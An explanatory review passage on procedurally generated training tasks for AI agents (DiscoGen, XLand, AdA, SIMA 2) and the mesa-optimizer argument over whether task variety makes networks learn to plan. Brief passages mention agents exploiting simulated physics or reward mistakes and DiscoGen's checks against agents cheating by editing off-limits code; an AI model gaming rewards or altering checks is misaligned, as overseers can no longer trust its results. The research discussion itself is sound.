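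Of 100 themes, 65 led to environments that passed. Zhang and colleagues then picked 36 that covered a range of rules and were neither trivial nor hopelessly hard, with 358 levels between them.

The third check is a sensible way to catch broken rewards, but it could also discard a sound task that needs a skill the stronger model is bad at. An environment can pass all three checks and still have a simple trick that solves every level. Zhang and colleagues built the collection to measure how well language models learn across environments, but its 36 environments are few compared with the thousands of levels agents needed in Procgen before they stopped memorising.

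*Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoGen, which produces about 100 billion tasks without using a language model to write them. The learner is a language model that has to invent part of a machine-learning algorithm, such as the rule that measures an image classifier's mistakes. A short configuration file defines each task by seven settings, including the research area, the parts of the program the learner may change, the datasets it can experiment on and the hidden datasets for the final test.

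For a research area with m changeable parts, d datasets and b versions of the underlying program, the number of tasks is

N = 2 · 3 · b · (2<sup>m</sup> − 1) · (3<sup>d</sup> − 2<sup>d+1</sup> + 1)

In the formula, the 2 and the 3 are the numbers of possible starting points (an empty template or a standard algorithm) and possible measures of success (performance, energy or time). At least one of the m parts must be changeable, which gives 2<sup>m</sup> − 1 choices. Each of the d datasets can be used for practice, for the test or not at all, which gives 3<sup>d</sup> combinations, and the remaining terms remove those with no practice dataset or no test dataset. Six parts, two versions and four datasets give 37,800 tasks, and increasing the number of datasets to 12 gives about 396 million. Most of this growth comes from dividing the same datasets in new ways, so there are far fewer different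 problems than tasks.

In DiscoGen, people wrote the program for each research area and chose its datasets, and these stay fixed. The checks mainly prevent cheating. DiscoGen creates the final test code only after the agent has finished, and before the test it overwrites any changes the agent made to off-limits parts. An algorithm that works only on the practice datasets will therefore do badly. Goldie and colleagues tuned an agent's instructions on randomly generated tasks. Instructions tuned on a wider range of tasks worked better, even in research areas left out of the tuning.

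Video models could remove the need for environment code. Hughes and colleagues cite Genie, a learned world model, and Sora, which generates video from text, as evidence that such models can act as simulators. They suggested in 2024 that these simulators, combined with a learned reward model, could supply an open-ended curriculum of tasks far more varied and lifelike than existing ones. The scenery, objects and events could vary between tasks, while the learned physics would stay the same. The tasks would be harder to check than those in XLand or AutoEnv because there are no written rules for a program to inspect. An agent could also learn to exploit mistakes in the simulated physics or the rewards.

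## What agents trained on open-ended tasks can do

DeepMind trained one agent in the original XLand in 2021 and another in XLand 2.0 in 2023. Both succeeded at many tasks they had never seen. The agents are old by the field's standards, but DeepMind published their failures as well as their successes, and the failures are good evidence of how the agents chose their actions.

### Scoring one agent on thousands of games

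The test set for the 2021 agent had 11,746 tasks, made by pairing each of 1,678 combinations of a world and a game with seven different co-players. The best possible score varies greatly between tasks and is unknown for most of them. A player that has to hold a sphere at its feet can earn nearly all of the 900 points, while one that has to take the sphere from a skilled opponent may earn only a few, so an average score would mostly measure success at the easy games.

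In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, the researchers therefore set a reference score for each game, using agents they had already trained. This is the highest score that a mixture of those agents can guarantee, whichever co-player it gets. The table gives a made-up example with two older agents, A and B.

| Player | Score with co-player X | Score with co-player Y | Worst result |
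|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 200 | 300 | 200 |
| A a quarter of the time, otherwise B | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| New agent | 300 | 280 | 280 |

No other mixture of A and B guarantees more than 250, so 250 is the reference score. The new agent's worst result is 280, or 112% of the reference. If its worst result had been 205, it would have scored 82%. A score above 100% means the agent did better than the older agents, some of which had trained only on simpler tasks, but not that it played perfectly.

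Stooke and colleagues trained five generations of agents, and each after the first began by imitating the previous generation's best agent. In the first two generations, an agent earned a reward for reaching its goal, then for undoing it, then for reaching it again. This made agents explore much more. Agents cannot see their reward, so under ordinary training they risk losing it whenever they disturb a situation that may already be earning it.

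DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) reports that after two generations, the best agent earned some reward in 91% of the test tasks. However, it scored only 23% of the reference at the 10th percentile, meaning it did at least that well on nine tasks out of ten, and 79% at the median. Later generations trained on the ordinary reward. After 200 billion steps on 3.4 million different tasks, the final agent scored 82% at the 10th percentile and 112% at the median.

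The final agent earned some reward in 95% of the test tasks. Nearly all the remaining tasks required it to make an opponent hold an object or stand on a particular floor, which a player usually cannot force, and in one a physics bug put the object out of reach. The agent therefore earned reward in every test task that a human could solve. However, a single rewarded step out of 900 is enough to count, so the agent's 10th-percentile score is better evidence of competence.

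### Games it had never played

The researchers also wrote 42 tasks by hand and kept them out of training. The final agent averaged 585 points on these, which is at least 65% of the best possible score, since no player can earn more than 900. The table compares the final agent with the best fourth-generation agent on four of these tasks.

| Game | Fourth generation | Fifth generation |
|---|---|---|
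| Capture the flag: bring the opponent's cube to your own base | Often could not find the way home | Usually got back |
| Hide and seek, as the hider | Moved about erratically | Moved away from the seeker, often to the far side of a platform |
| Keep a sphere off the floor at the foot of a slope without holding it | Lifted and dropped it, earning reward while it fell | Threw it up the slope, then often trapped it between its body and a wall |
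| Rock-paper-scissors with coloured spheres, against an opponent that only wants yellow | Picked up a sphere at random | Stole the yellow sphere |

These games were new to the agent, but their parts were familiar. Hide and seek was not a training game, for example, but many training games rewarded the agent for keeping another player in view. In the rock-paper-scissors game, purple beats yellow and the opponent did not compete for the purple sphere, so taking it would probably have been easier than holding on to a yellow sphere that the opponent kept trying to get back. Neither generation of the agent made a particular effort to take the purple sphere.

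Stooke and colleagues also tested the agent on goals that changed partway through an episode, which never happened in training. They chose 500 simple tasks and made each episode 50% longer. The goal changed after the first third of the episode, and the co-players stood still throughout. The agent scored almost exactly as well on the second goal as an agent whose memory the researchers had wiped when the goal changed.

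The agent had therefore not settled into a routine for the first goal the way a habitual animal might have. But it receives a description of its current goal at every step, so it only needs to follow the new description, as the thermostat in the earlier example does.

The agent's behaviour towards other players also changed during training. In a version of the game of chicken, where each player can cooperate or try to dominate, the agent cooperated more with copies of itself as training went on. It was more likely to dominate versions of itself taken from very early in training. Stooke and colleagues suggest that cooperation may be harder with a less capable partner.

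### A lucky ramp and a fatal chasm

One hand-written task placed a purple pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp. The world generator never produces such a world, so the agent had never needed to build a way up. It first moved around as if looking for a ramp, then began throwing objects. After about five seconds, a slab happened to land partly on the upper floor. The agent froze the slab with its gadget, climbed it and reached the pyramid.

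The agent threw a slab and froze it where it formed a ramp to a pyramid. This looks like tool use, but the timing of the agent's reward estimates suggests luck. Its network constantly estimates how much reward is still to come, and the estimate rose sharply only when the agent saw the pyramid with the frozen slab leading to it. If the agent had thrown the slab in order to build a ramp, the estimate should have risen sooner. Freezing the slab at the right moment is harder to explain by luck, although the agent may have had a general tendency to freeze objects.

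Stooke and colleagues offer two explanations for the throwing. The agent may have been looking for a ramp under the objects, or it may have learned to disturb its surroundings whenever it did not know what to do. DeepMind also published videos of the same agents reaching the pyramid in other ways, and says that such behaviours often look accidental but occur consistently. The second explanation would account for both observations, because an agent that keeps disturbing its surroundings will regularly succeed by chance.

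The agent did something similar in a puzzle where it had to put black and yellow cubes near a purple one but not near each other, which meant lining them up with purple in the middle. It pushed the cubes together, looked at them, and rearranged them repeatedly. After about 50 seconds it found the right order and stopped. To stop, it had to recognise from what it saw that it had succeeded, but nothing in its behaviour suggests that it worked out the order beforehand.

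Trial and error should work much less well when a task takes several steps in the right order and gives no reward along the way. The agent failed tasks that required more than one ramp. A planner would see the first ramp as a step towards the second, but an agent that moves objects around until something works has no reason to value the first one.

The agent also failed when a chasm lay between it and its target. It could have used a ramp as a bridge, but it fell in and could not get out. No training world had contained a place without an exit, and Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agents assume they cannot get trapped. This failure does not rule out planning, because an agent that predicted the results of its moves from its training would also have expected a way out. Whether or not the agent planned, its policy relied on a fixed feature of its training worlds, as the policies of CoinRun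 agents did when the coin was always on the right during training.

In another task, the agent had to get a co-player onto a particular floor. The co-player always followed the agent, so the agent only had to walk there. But the agent could not see the co-player's goal, and it never experimented to find out how the co-player would respond. After 100 million more training steps on this task alone, which took about 30 minutes, the agent learned to lead the co-player to the floor.

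The same half-hour of extra training helped on every hand-written task the researchers tried. The average score rose from 39% to 77% of the 900-point maximum, while an agent trained from scratch for the same time reached 9%. The agent's training in XLand therefore gave it a good starting point for new tasks, even when it was not enough to solve them.

### Heuristics, or something more

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, by Stooke and colleagues, describes what its agent learned as "general heuristic behaviours". The agent experiments until it recognises a rewarding situation, seeks out other players to see what they are doing whatever its own goal is, and tags any player holding an object that matters to its goal, whatever that player intends. In each case the agent responds to a cue without working out the consequences, so its tagging could remove a player who was about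 to help.

*How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained*, a post on the AI safety discussion site Alignment Forum, called the agent's generality unprecedented for reinforcement learning. Other online commenters described the agent as a very weak form of artificial general intelligence and expected much stronger versions after a few more papers.

These readers were mostly pointing to how many games the agent could play, which was fair, since earlier game-playing agents could usually play only the games they had trained on. But playing many games does not show that an agent plans, because a few broad heuristics can cover many games. The ramp, the cubes and the missed purple sphere all fit DeepMind's description better than they fit planning.

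The best evidence that these agents use more than heuristics comes from a task with three ways to earn reward. The agent was heading for one of them, putting a black pyramid on an orange floor, when it saw a yellow sphere. Its estimate for another option, putting the pyramid near the yellow sphere, rose sharply, and it took the pyramid there instead. The agent compared expected results, and the comparison influenced what it did.

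However, the designers built the comparison into the network by giving it a separate estimate for each option in the goal. The estimates also work like the cached values described earlier, which require no search. The agent chose between goals, but it may not have had a plan for reaching either.

### An agent that learns hidden rules

The 2021 agent had to succeed on its first attempt. The 2023 agent, the Adaptive Agent (AdA), gets several attempts at each task in XLand 2.0, so it can use what it finds out about the hidden rules.

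*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* tests on 1,000 tasks whether its agent, AdA, does better when it gets more attempts. Only the last attempt counts, so extra attempts don't raise the score unless the agent does better on the last one. The researchers divide this score by the score of a version of AdA that had trained further on the test tasks. AdA's score rose with more attempts on over 80% of the tasks, and the biggest gain came from having two attempts instead of one.

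AdA's weights do not change during a test and the world resets after each attempt, so its improvement across attempts must come from what it remembers. This is a case of learning within an episode. AdA trained with one to six attempts per task but kept improving when given 13. It also did as well on its first attempt as an agent trained only for single attempts.

In its early attempts at the black-cube task described earlier, AdA tried different combinations of objects and either found the solution or reached a dead end. Once it found the solution, it gathered the right objects more efficiently each time. With eight attempts, it did nearly as well as the version with further training.

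#### Comparison with people

The Adaptive Agents Team also tested 100 people on 30 hand-written tasks. Each person learned the controls and basic rules on 23 practice tasks, then had a set number of attempts, from one to eight, at each test task. Both AdA and the people improved with more attempts, and AdA's median score rose at least as steeply as theirs on most tasks, which is what the team means by adapting on a human timescale.

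The comparison between AdA and human players is only rough, because some players reported lag in the controls, which may have lowered their scores. AdA also solved a version of a task called Small Workstation that people could not, probably because the task requires precise handling of many objects on a high plateau.

People could solve a task called Spacer Tool, but AdA could not. The player has to bring two objects together, but each disappears if the player lifts or touches it, so the player must push them with a third object. The team notes that such situations are extremely rare in XLand, so, as with the chasm, AdA had almost no chance to learn this in training. People have used one thing to move another all their lives.

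#### The memory it needs

The team compared three kinds of memory in networks of the same size. A plain recurrent network keeps a single summary of everything it has seen and updates it at each step. A second network adds attention, which lets it pick out relevant individual moments from those it has stored. The third network is a Transformer, the design used in most large language models, and relies on attention throughout.

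The Transformer performed best. The plain recurrent network failed to adapt over repeated attempts, but adding attention gave it most of the Transformer's performance. This makes sense in a task where a discovery in the first attempt may matter a thousand steps later and the agent cannot tell at the time which discoveries will matter.

A longer memory and more attempts in training also improved scores. Agents trained with up to six attempts stopped improving after 13 attempts, while agents trained with up to 24 attempts and a longer memory could keep adapting for more than 30 minutes. In addition to varied tasks, this kind of learning therefore requires a memory that can hold what the agent finds out and training that rewards the agent for using that memory.

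### More tasks, and more varied ones

The Adaptive Agents Team tested how the number of training tasks affects performance. They trained agents with networks of two sizes on the full pool of 25 billion tasks (50,000 worlds combined with 500,000 games) and on a smaller pool of 200 million (4,000 worlds combined with 50,000 games). Agents trained on the larger pool scored higher on new tasks. The gain was greater for the larger network and on the tasks the agents found hardest.

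The team concludes that large models are especially prone to overfitting a small pool of tasks. A rough calculation suggests that the agents could not have memorised the smaller pool task by task. Each agent trained for 25 billion steps, and an episode has one to six attempts of 75 to 300 steps each. If an average episode took about 650 steps, an agent could play only about 40 million episodes, a fifth of the number of tasks in the smaller pool.

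But the agent would have seen each of the 4,000 worlds about 10,000 times and each of the 50,000 games about 800 times. In the larger pool, it would have seen each world about 800 times and each game about 80 times. The number of different worlds and games therefore probably matters more than the number of combinations.

In one experiment, one group of agents trained on 4,000 worlds and another on a single empty room with 5,000 different arrangements of objects. Both groups trained on the same 50,000 games. In the empty room, making the network bigger stopped helping beyond about 42 million Transformer parameters and then began to hurt performance. With the varied worlds, bigger networks kept doing better up to at least 75 million. The two groups started by imitating different teachers, so the difference may have other causes. Still, agents seem to run out of things to learn when a generator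 only rearranges objects in an empty room, however many distinct tasks that produces.

### Learning is not yet planning

XLand 2.0 comes close to the condition Stephens proposed, and training in it produced an agent that learns, much as selection produced learning in the fruit flies.

But an agent can learn hidden rules without planning. It could try combinations of objects that have not failed before and, when one works, repeat it more quickly. Its last attempt would usually be better than its first, and it would avoid dead ends it had already found. This strategy is a longer version of the rule "choose whatever was good last time" in the earlier food example. The agent uses memory of what happened but does not predict the results of untried sequences of actions.

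The team describes AdA's early attempts as hypothesis-driven exploration. A more demanding test would let the agent discover the rules while pursuing one goal, then give it a different goal that requires combining them in a new order. This would distinguish an agent that can plan with the rules straight away from one that has learned only a successful routine and would have to start again.

AdA's first attempts also suggest that it does not look far ahead. AdA can see how many attempts it will get, and in some tasks that number should affect what it does first. In a made-up example, a safe method earns 10 points per attempt, while spending the first attempt on a search earns nothing but has an even chance of finding a method that earns 30. With one attempt, the agent should take the safe 10. With eight, playing safe earns 80, while searching first earns an average of 140, because each of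 the seven remaining attempts is equally likely to earn 30 or 10.

AdA's scores on the first attempt were nearly identical whether it had one attempt or eight. The team says that not sacrificing early reward to explore may be the best policy in XLand 2.0, where the agent may be able to explore without losing much reward. The training may also have discouraged early sacrifices, because it counted the reward from every attempt and gave later rewards less weight.

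During training, AdA's network learns to predict rewards, values and its own actions up to four steps ahead, or about half a second. These predictions improve training, but AdA does not search through them before it moves. Its behaviour alone cannot show whether the network has learned to search in some other way.

### Agents built on language models

DeepMind's later agents rely much less on generated tasks. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent built on a small version of Gemini, Google's family of AI models, already trained on huge amounts of text and images. The agent sees the screen and uses a virtual keyboard and mouse. It learned mostly from recordings of people playing in seven commercial video games and three research environments, followed by reinforcement learning in the same ten. In 2021, some commenters expected developers to combine game-playing agents with language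 models, roughly as SIMA 2 does.

SIMA 2 played two games it had not trained on: Minecraft and ASKA, a Viking survival game released in June 2024. It beat its predecessor, SIMA 1, by more than ten percentage points in both. In Minecraft, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while SIMA 1 did so in two.

People who had never played these games succeeded on their first attempts at about 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks and 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks. SIMA 2's developers describe it as approaching that level but warn against close comparison, because people more often ran out of time and the agent more often explored badly. ASKA is a better test than Minecraft of how the agent handles unfamiliar games, since Gemini's training data contains a great deal about Minecraft.

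Gemini models could describe what to do in a game, but without training on gameplay they mostly could not do it. The small model completed only 3.2% of tasks in the ten training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%, even after the team put considerable effort into its instructions. Training on gameplay fixed much of this problem, but the model's scores fell by 8.4% on a coding benchmark, 15.4% on mathematics and 19.5% on science questions.

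#### Plans in words

Unlike AdA, SIMA 2 can write down its reasoning before it acts. When told to go to "the house colored like a ripe tomato", it reasoned that this meant the red house down the street and went there. It can also state a plan and carry it out, such as looking around for a campfire and walking to it when one comes into view.

These written steps look more like plans than anything in the XLand agents' behaviour, but they may not guide what the agent does. Recordings of human play contain no reasoning, so the team had Gemini Pro write reasoning to match actions that players had already taken, and trained SIMA 2 on the result. An agent trained this way could learn to give a sensible explanation for an action it would have taken anyway. The tomato example suggests that the written reasoning does affect the action, because the agent had to work out what the instruction meant. A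 stronger test would be to change the written plan and see whether the agent's route changes too.

The team also paired SIMA 2 with Gemini Pro, which watches the game, periodically writes an instruction and keeps a written summary for later. Together they built a campfire from a diagram, collecting wood and stone and then finding the right menu. This divides the work between a slow planner and a fast player, somewhat like the simulated prey that planned only at important points. The team presents the pairing as a demonstration and does not compare success rates.

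#### Practising in new worlds

SIMA 2 can improve in a new game without human recordings. One Gemini model sets it tasks, another scores its attempts from 0 to 100, and SIMA 2 trains on the results. In the game ASKA, it at first succeeded, with a score of at least 50, on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of practice, it succeeded on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people with hours of experience in the game.

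The same model supplied the rewards and scored the final results, so some of the gain may reflect its preferences more than the agent's skill. A separate test suggests that the agent did become more skilled. After the agent had practised tasks chosen by the task-setting model, the team gave it instructions by hand. It got much further in the game than before and built a shelter within an hour.

The closest link to open-ended generators is an experiment with Genie 3, which, according to Google DeepMind (2025), creates a 3D world in real time from an image or a written prompt. SIMA 2 practised in generated city scenes and improved on nearly all its practice tasks, often by 25 points or more. It also improved on most tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not practised. The tasks mostly involved finding and reaching things, so the result is evidence that navigation skill carries over from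 one kind of scenery to another.

This practice changes the network's weights, so it is not learning within an episode. It is closer to continued selection in animals than to an individual animal learning from experience. Human novices, by contrast, needed only two or three tasks to learn how ASKA or Minecraft worked, so the team had to measure them on their very first attempts. The team kept SIMA 2's memory short so that the agent could react quickly, and it still struggles with long tasks that require many steps and checks on whether it has reached its goal.

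## The argument that diverse tasks favour planning

AdA trained on billions of tasks and learned how to learn, but its behaviour gave no clear sign that it plans. The best-known argument for expecting varied tasks to lead to planning comes from Hubinger and colleagues, who asked when training would produce a mesa-optimizer, a network that itself searches for the best options. A network that compares courses of action before it moves would usually count as one. They gave theoretical reasons but no examples, because they expected mesa-optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

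### Why variety might favour search

The argument has five steps:

1. Doing well at a task requires narrowing down the possible policies or actions by some minimum amount.
2. Training can do the narrowing in advance, or the network can do it while it runs.
3. Training has to divide its narrowing among all the situations the network will meet, but a running network can spend all of its own on the situation it is in.
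4. Finding a network that can search takes about as much training however many situations there are.
5. Training arrives at whichever division of the work performs best.

As the number of situations grows, the network gets less training on each one, so at some point it does better by working out what to do on the spot.

Hubinger and colleagues call this narrowing of options optimisation power and measure it in bits, each of which halves the options that remain. Choosing the best of 1,024 plans supplies ten bits. Optimisation power is harder to measure for gradient descent, which doesn't work through a list of options. One reader, commenting on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the version of the argument on an online forum, suggested measuring it by the share of all possible weight settings that would do at least as well as the trained network. If that share is one in 2<sup>100</sup>, training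 has supplied 100 bits.

A network has no reason to search in tasks like tic-tac-toe, where a few simple rules are enough for perfect play. The strongest programs for chess, Go and shogi in 2019 combined learned heuristics with a hand-coded search. Hubinger and colleagues attributed this to the diverse, branching nature of those games. They thought most networks of the time were collections of well-tuned heuristics, because developers used far more computation to train a network than to run it.

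### The toy model

Hubinger and colleagues express the trade-off as a formula for the optimisation power that goes into each situation:

(P − f(x)) / N + x

P is the optimisation power of the training run, which should grow roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. N is the number of situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. The network adds x bits of search when it runs, and f(x) is the part of P needed to find a network that can search that well. The rest of P is divided equally among the N situations. Training selects the x that maximises x + (P − f(x))/N, the total optimisation for each situation.

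Suppose that P is 10,000 and f(x) is x², so that better search becomes steadily harder to find. The best x is then N/2, as long as f(x) does not exceed P. With 1,000 situations it would be 500, but finding a network that good at searching would take 250,000 bits. The best x is therefore 100, where f(x) uses up all of P.

| Situations (N) | Total without search | Best x | Total with search | Total if x cannot exceed 12 |
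|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,002.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 125 | 110.6 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 21.9 |

Search makes almost no difference with 10 situations and raises the total tenfold with 1,000.

The last column accounts for the limited computation a network has when it runs, which Hubinger and colleagues mention in a footnote. A network that tried plans and kept the best would need about 10<sup>30</sup> of them to supply 100 bits. Mugan and MacIver's planning prey simulated up to 5,000 future positions before each move, and choosing the best of 5,000 options supplies about 12 bits. With this limit, search still doubles the total for 1,000 situations, but its advantage is much smaller than without it. A search that skips hopeless plans would do better with the same computation.

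The result depends heavily on f. If learning to search used up Nx of P, the total would be (P − Nx)/N + x, which equals P/N for any x, so search would bring no advantage. If it used up Nx²/10, the best x would be 5 and search would add 2.5 bits, whatever the value of N. Search would then help, but more variety would not favour more of it. Variety favours ever more search only if the amount of P needed to learn it grows more slowly than the number of situations.

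### The argument from compression

Hubinger and colleagues also give an argument for planning that does not need much task variety. Training tends to favour simple policies, and a search procedure can encode a long policy compactly. No network could store the right move for every chess position, but a tree search guided by heuristics works in all of them. Compression helps when the details vary but the overall structure stays the same, so it does not help a network learn random labels for images.

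Their example is a network that has to produce a path through a single long maze. If the maze has 5,000 junctions with two choices at each, storing every turn takes 5,000 bits, while a program that finds a path through any maze might take 2,000 (both figures are made up). If training favours short programs strongly enough, it may find the general one, and the network would then solve new mazes after training on only one.

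Short programs need not plan, however. The wall-following rule, for example, is shorter than most search procedures. A network that traced the wall on an internal map and removed the dead ends before choosing its moves would be planning, but a mouse that follows the wall as it moves is not. Both use the same short rule, so a preference for short programs does not determine whether an agent applies it before moving or while moving.

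The pressure towards short programs also seems weak in practice. Cobbe and colleagues' agents still partly memorised their mazes after training on 1,000 of them. Hubinger and colleagues note that the pressure to compress is stronger in evolution, because brains have to be built from a string of DNA, while gradient descent sets every weight directly.

### Why a million levels may be one situation

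The N in the toy model counts situations that have nothing in common, not the levels a generator can produce. Hubinger and colleagues admit that this definition is vague, because an environment can keep the same high-level features while its details change at random. CoinRun has about four billion levels, but "run right and jump over obstacles" works in nearly all of them, so its N is close to one.

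Training that helps in every level does not have to be divided among levels. One commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* gave the example of GPT-2, a language model that does well at many tasks using the same method of prediction. The commenter thought that adding such tasks makes shared training more worthwhile.

Suppose we change the toy model so that an agent needs 70 bits to do well in any level, and general rules can supply 60 of them. Search then has to supply at most ten, however many levels there are. If general rules can supply all 70, the agent has no need to search, even if the generator never stops producing new levels. A generator therefore puts pressure on agents to search only to the extent that general rules can't supply the information they need.

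Generators differ greatly in how much their levels have in common. Cobbe and colleagues' agents needed many more levels to generalise in mazes than in CoinRun, which suggests that mazes have less in common with each other than platform levels do. But even in mazes, ACCEL agents learned to follow a wall, which requires no planning. Adding tasks can also add very little variety. In AdA's case, the number of different worlds and games probably mattered more than the number of ways to combine them.

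### Does learning to search cost the same everywhere?

The toy model also assumes that f does not depend on N. Hubinger and colleagues justify this by saying that optimisation is a general procedure that looks much the same in any environment. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, called the claim "blatantly false" in the forum discussion, unless only idealised planners such as AIXI count as optimizers. (AIXI is a theoretical agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its world, which no real machine could do.)

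Shah's reason is that a search that starts from nothing repeats work that training has already done. To avoid this, the network needs knowledge of the environment built into its search, and that knowledge differs between environments. How hard a search is also depends on the structure of the problem. For example, finding the longest route through a network of one-way streets is easy if no route ever leads back to its starting point, but extremely hard in general.

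Hubinger replied that the cost definitely varies with the environment, and that the footnote should call it only relatively independent. He suspected that environments differ mostly in how much search they require, and less in how hard it is to learn a given amount of search. If so, the real f is closer to x² than to Nx. Neither offered a measurement, and the toy model cannot provide one.

Shah also pointed out that search works in a new situation only if the agent can tell which actions are available, what each would lead to and how good the results would be. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, could search because its programmers gave it the exact rules. An agent in XLand 2.0 starts each task without knowing some of the rules, so it has to discover them before search can give the right answer. This is a problem for the argument that diverse tasks favour planning, because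 the more the rules vary between tasks, the less an agent can rely on a world model it learned in training.

### Could heuristics be enough?

Shah doubted that hard games require a network to search. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which played the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, did well without a hand-coded search. He expected AlphaZero to remain very good without its search and to keep improving with a larger network and more training.

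Hubinger believed that AlphaZero without its search played at about International Master level, well below its full strength, and suspected that the network had learned to do some searching internally. He thought that an agent can do fairly well in a diverse environment with heuristics alone, but does better with some search and keeps improving as it searches more. Shah held that heuristics are enough for any level of performance. He suspected that if a network did seem to search, a larger one with the same training would not.

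Another commenter answered with a game that a pattern-matcher seems unable to play well. On each turn, a player adds "A" or "B" to a string, and SHA256, a standard scrambling function, replaces the string with an unpredictable one. After ten turns, the first player wins if the final string's first binary digit is 1. In the one-player version, which starts from a random string, a player who chooses without calculating wins half the time, but one who computes the function in advance finds a winning sequence after about two tries on average.

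Shah accepted the example and limited his claim to "realistic" tasks, which he could not yet define. Another commenter suggested that machine learning is a realistic task that seems hard to do without search. Shah replied that people and meta-learned networks learn reasonably well without searching, at least on a strict definition of search.

Generated tasks have less regularity than chess and more than the scrambling game. In chess, features such as an exposed king carry over from one position to another, so heuristics work well. The scrambling function destroys all regularities of this kind. A maze keeps a few, and its designer can decide how many. For example, closed loops make the wall-following rule fail, and a tight time limit makes it too slow.

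### The price of thinking at run time

A trained network has a fixed budget of computation for each decision. In *inner search processes are not compute efficient*, Ivan Vendrov puts a typical budget at about 50 sequential steps, each with up to 100 million multiplications and additions. Search uses some of this computation, which the network could use for better heuristics instead.

One weakness of the argument from compression is that it counts only the length of a program and ignores how long it runs. Vendrov gives the example of bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it happens to be in order. It is probably the shortest sorting program, but it takes an average of 3.6 million shuffles to sort ten different items. Gradient descent chooses among programs that all finish within the computing budget, so being short is by itself much less of an advantage.

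Simple search also has rapidly diminishing returns. A network that can evaluate 100 plans before it acts gains fewer than seven bits, and it has to double the number of plans to gain one more. Better heuristics may greatly reduce the computation needed for each bit.

Hubinger and colleagues accept that a penalty on running time would favour doing the optimization during training instead of at run time. They conjecture that the smallest circuit that solves a problem is never a mesa-optimizer. They add that memory relaxes the limit on computation, because a network that stores intermediate results can continue a computation over many steps. Agents with memory can therefore do more planning than agents without it, and most Procgen agents have none.

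Vendrov makes an exception for agents in randomised mazes. Mazes have few regularities that an agent could exploit, so search is efficient compared with the alternatives, and a bias towards simple programs might then be enough for agents to learn it. Mazes are therefore a good place to look for learned planning, but a poor guide to environments with many shortcuts.

### Learning can do the same job

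An agent can adapt to a new situation by trying actions and remembering the results, without planning ahead. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) tested this with several kinds of memory, in agents that had nine attempts at the same layout of a task called Key-to-Door. It reports that agents with a memory of earlier attempts opened the door in about 15% of first attempts and more than 80% of ninth attempts, because they reused the layout they had found. An agent without this memory did about as well on later attempts as on its first.

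The layouts varied, and the agents needed to remember the one they were in. In terms of the toy model, they got their extra bits from the world, which took time and failed attempts. Search would have an advantage where attempts are few or mistakes are fatal, as for a prey animal or an agent on the edge of a chasm. A generator that allows many attempts without penalty removes much of that advantage.

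In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Shah says he expects developers to train AI on a huge variety of tasks. He thinks gradient descent is too simple and inefficient to do sophisticated learning itself, so it will have to produce a network that learns in its own way. If general AI arrives within two decades by essentially current methods, he gives about a 70% chance that it will be a mesa-optimizer. He therefore agrees that variety pushes networks towards adapting at run time, but doubts that this adaptation requires explicit search.

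### When trained networks learn and when they don't

Researchers can test whether variety produces even learning, let alone planning, by varying it directly. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) gave networks a choice between two slot-machine arms. One arm always paid 0. The other paid a random amount around an average that stayed the same within an episode but changed between episodes. These averages had a mean of −1 and a spread that the researchers controlled. The researchers also controlled the number of pulls in an episode, which they called the agent's lifetime, and how much single payments varied, which determined how long the arm's average took to learn.

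Trying the uncertain arm loses 1 on average, but the agent can keep using the arm if it turns out to be good. In the simplest case, where one pull reveals the arm's average exactly, it is possible to calculate how long a life must be for that pull to be worthwhile:

| Spread of the arm's average between lives | Lives in which the arm is worth using | Shortest life in which to try it |
|---|---|---|
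| 0.5 | 2% | 237 pulls |
| 1 | 16% | 14 pulls |
| 2 | 31% | 4 pulls |

More variable rewards can therefore have the same effect as a shorter lifetime. When rewards vary more, a single pull reveals less, and the agent has to explore for longer. Not learning can then be the best strategy even if the right choice differs from life to life, because the agent would discover that choice too late to benefit. In the earlier example of an animal that met food 20 times, the right choice also differed between lives and the lifetime was also limited, but one taste was enough to identify the good food.

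Lange and Sprekeler trained recurrent networks, which have a memory, across a grid of these conditions. The networks' behaviour closely matched the theory. In some conditions they explored and then settled on the better arm, and in others they always chose the safe arm, even when it was worse. With a longer lifetime, learning was the better strategy in more conditions.

The boundary between the two strategies was sharp. The researchers trained 1,000 networks just on the side of the boundary where learning was better. The networks differed only in the random starting point of training, yet some learned to explore while others never tried the uncertain arm. Further from the boundary, all 1,000 behaved alike.

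Hubinger and colleagues themselves question the assumption that training always finds the best division of the work, because gradient descent improves a network in small steps, and a search procedure may bring no benefit until most of its parts are in place. Some of Lange and Sprekeler's networks got stuck even though they only had to learn to explore one arm, which is much simpler than learning to plan.

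A second experiment placed three rewards in a 6×6 grid. The small reward was always in the same place, the medium one could be in any of five places and the large one in any of 11. Networks trained with short lifetimes kept going to the small reward, starting again from the same corner each time they reached it. Those with longer lifetimes looked for the medium reward, and those with the longest looked for the large one. All the networks faced the same range of mazes, so the differences in exploration were due to lifetime alone.

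The networks with long lifetimes also came closer to planning. Once they had found the large reward, they took a shorter path to it than on their first visit, and when too little time remained to reach it again, they went to the small reward. Lange and Sprekeler call this a clear sign of model-based behaviour. But the grid was always the same size and the networks could see the time, so a learned rule linking the time left to each goal's distance would produce the same behaviour.

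### How many tasks it takes to stop memorising

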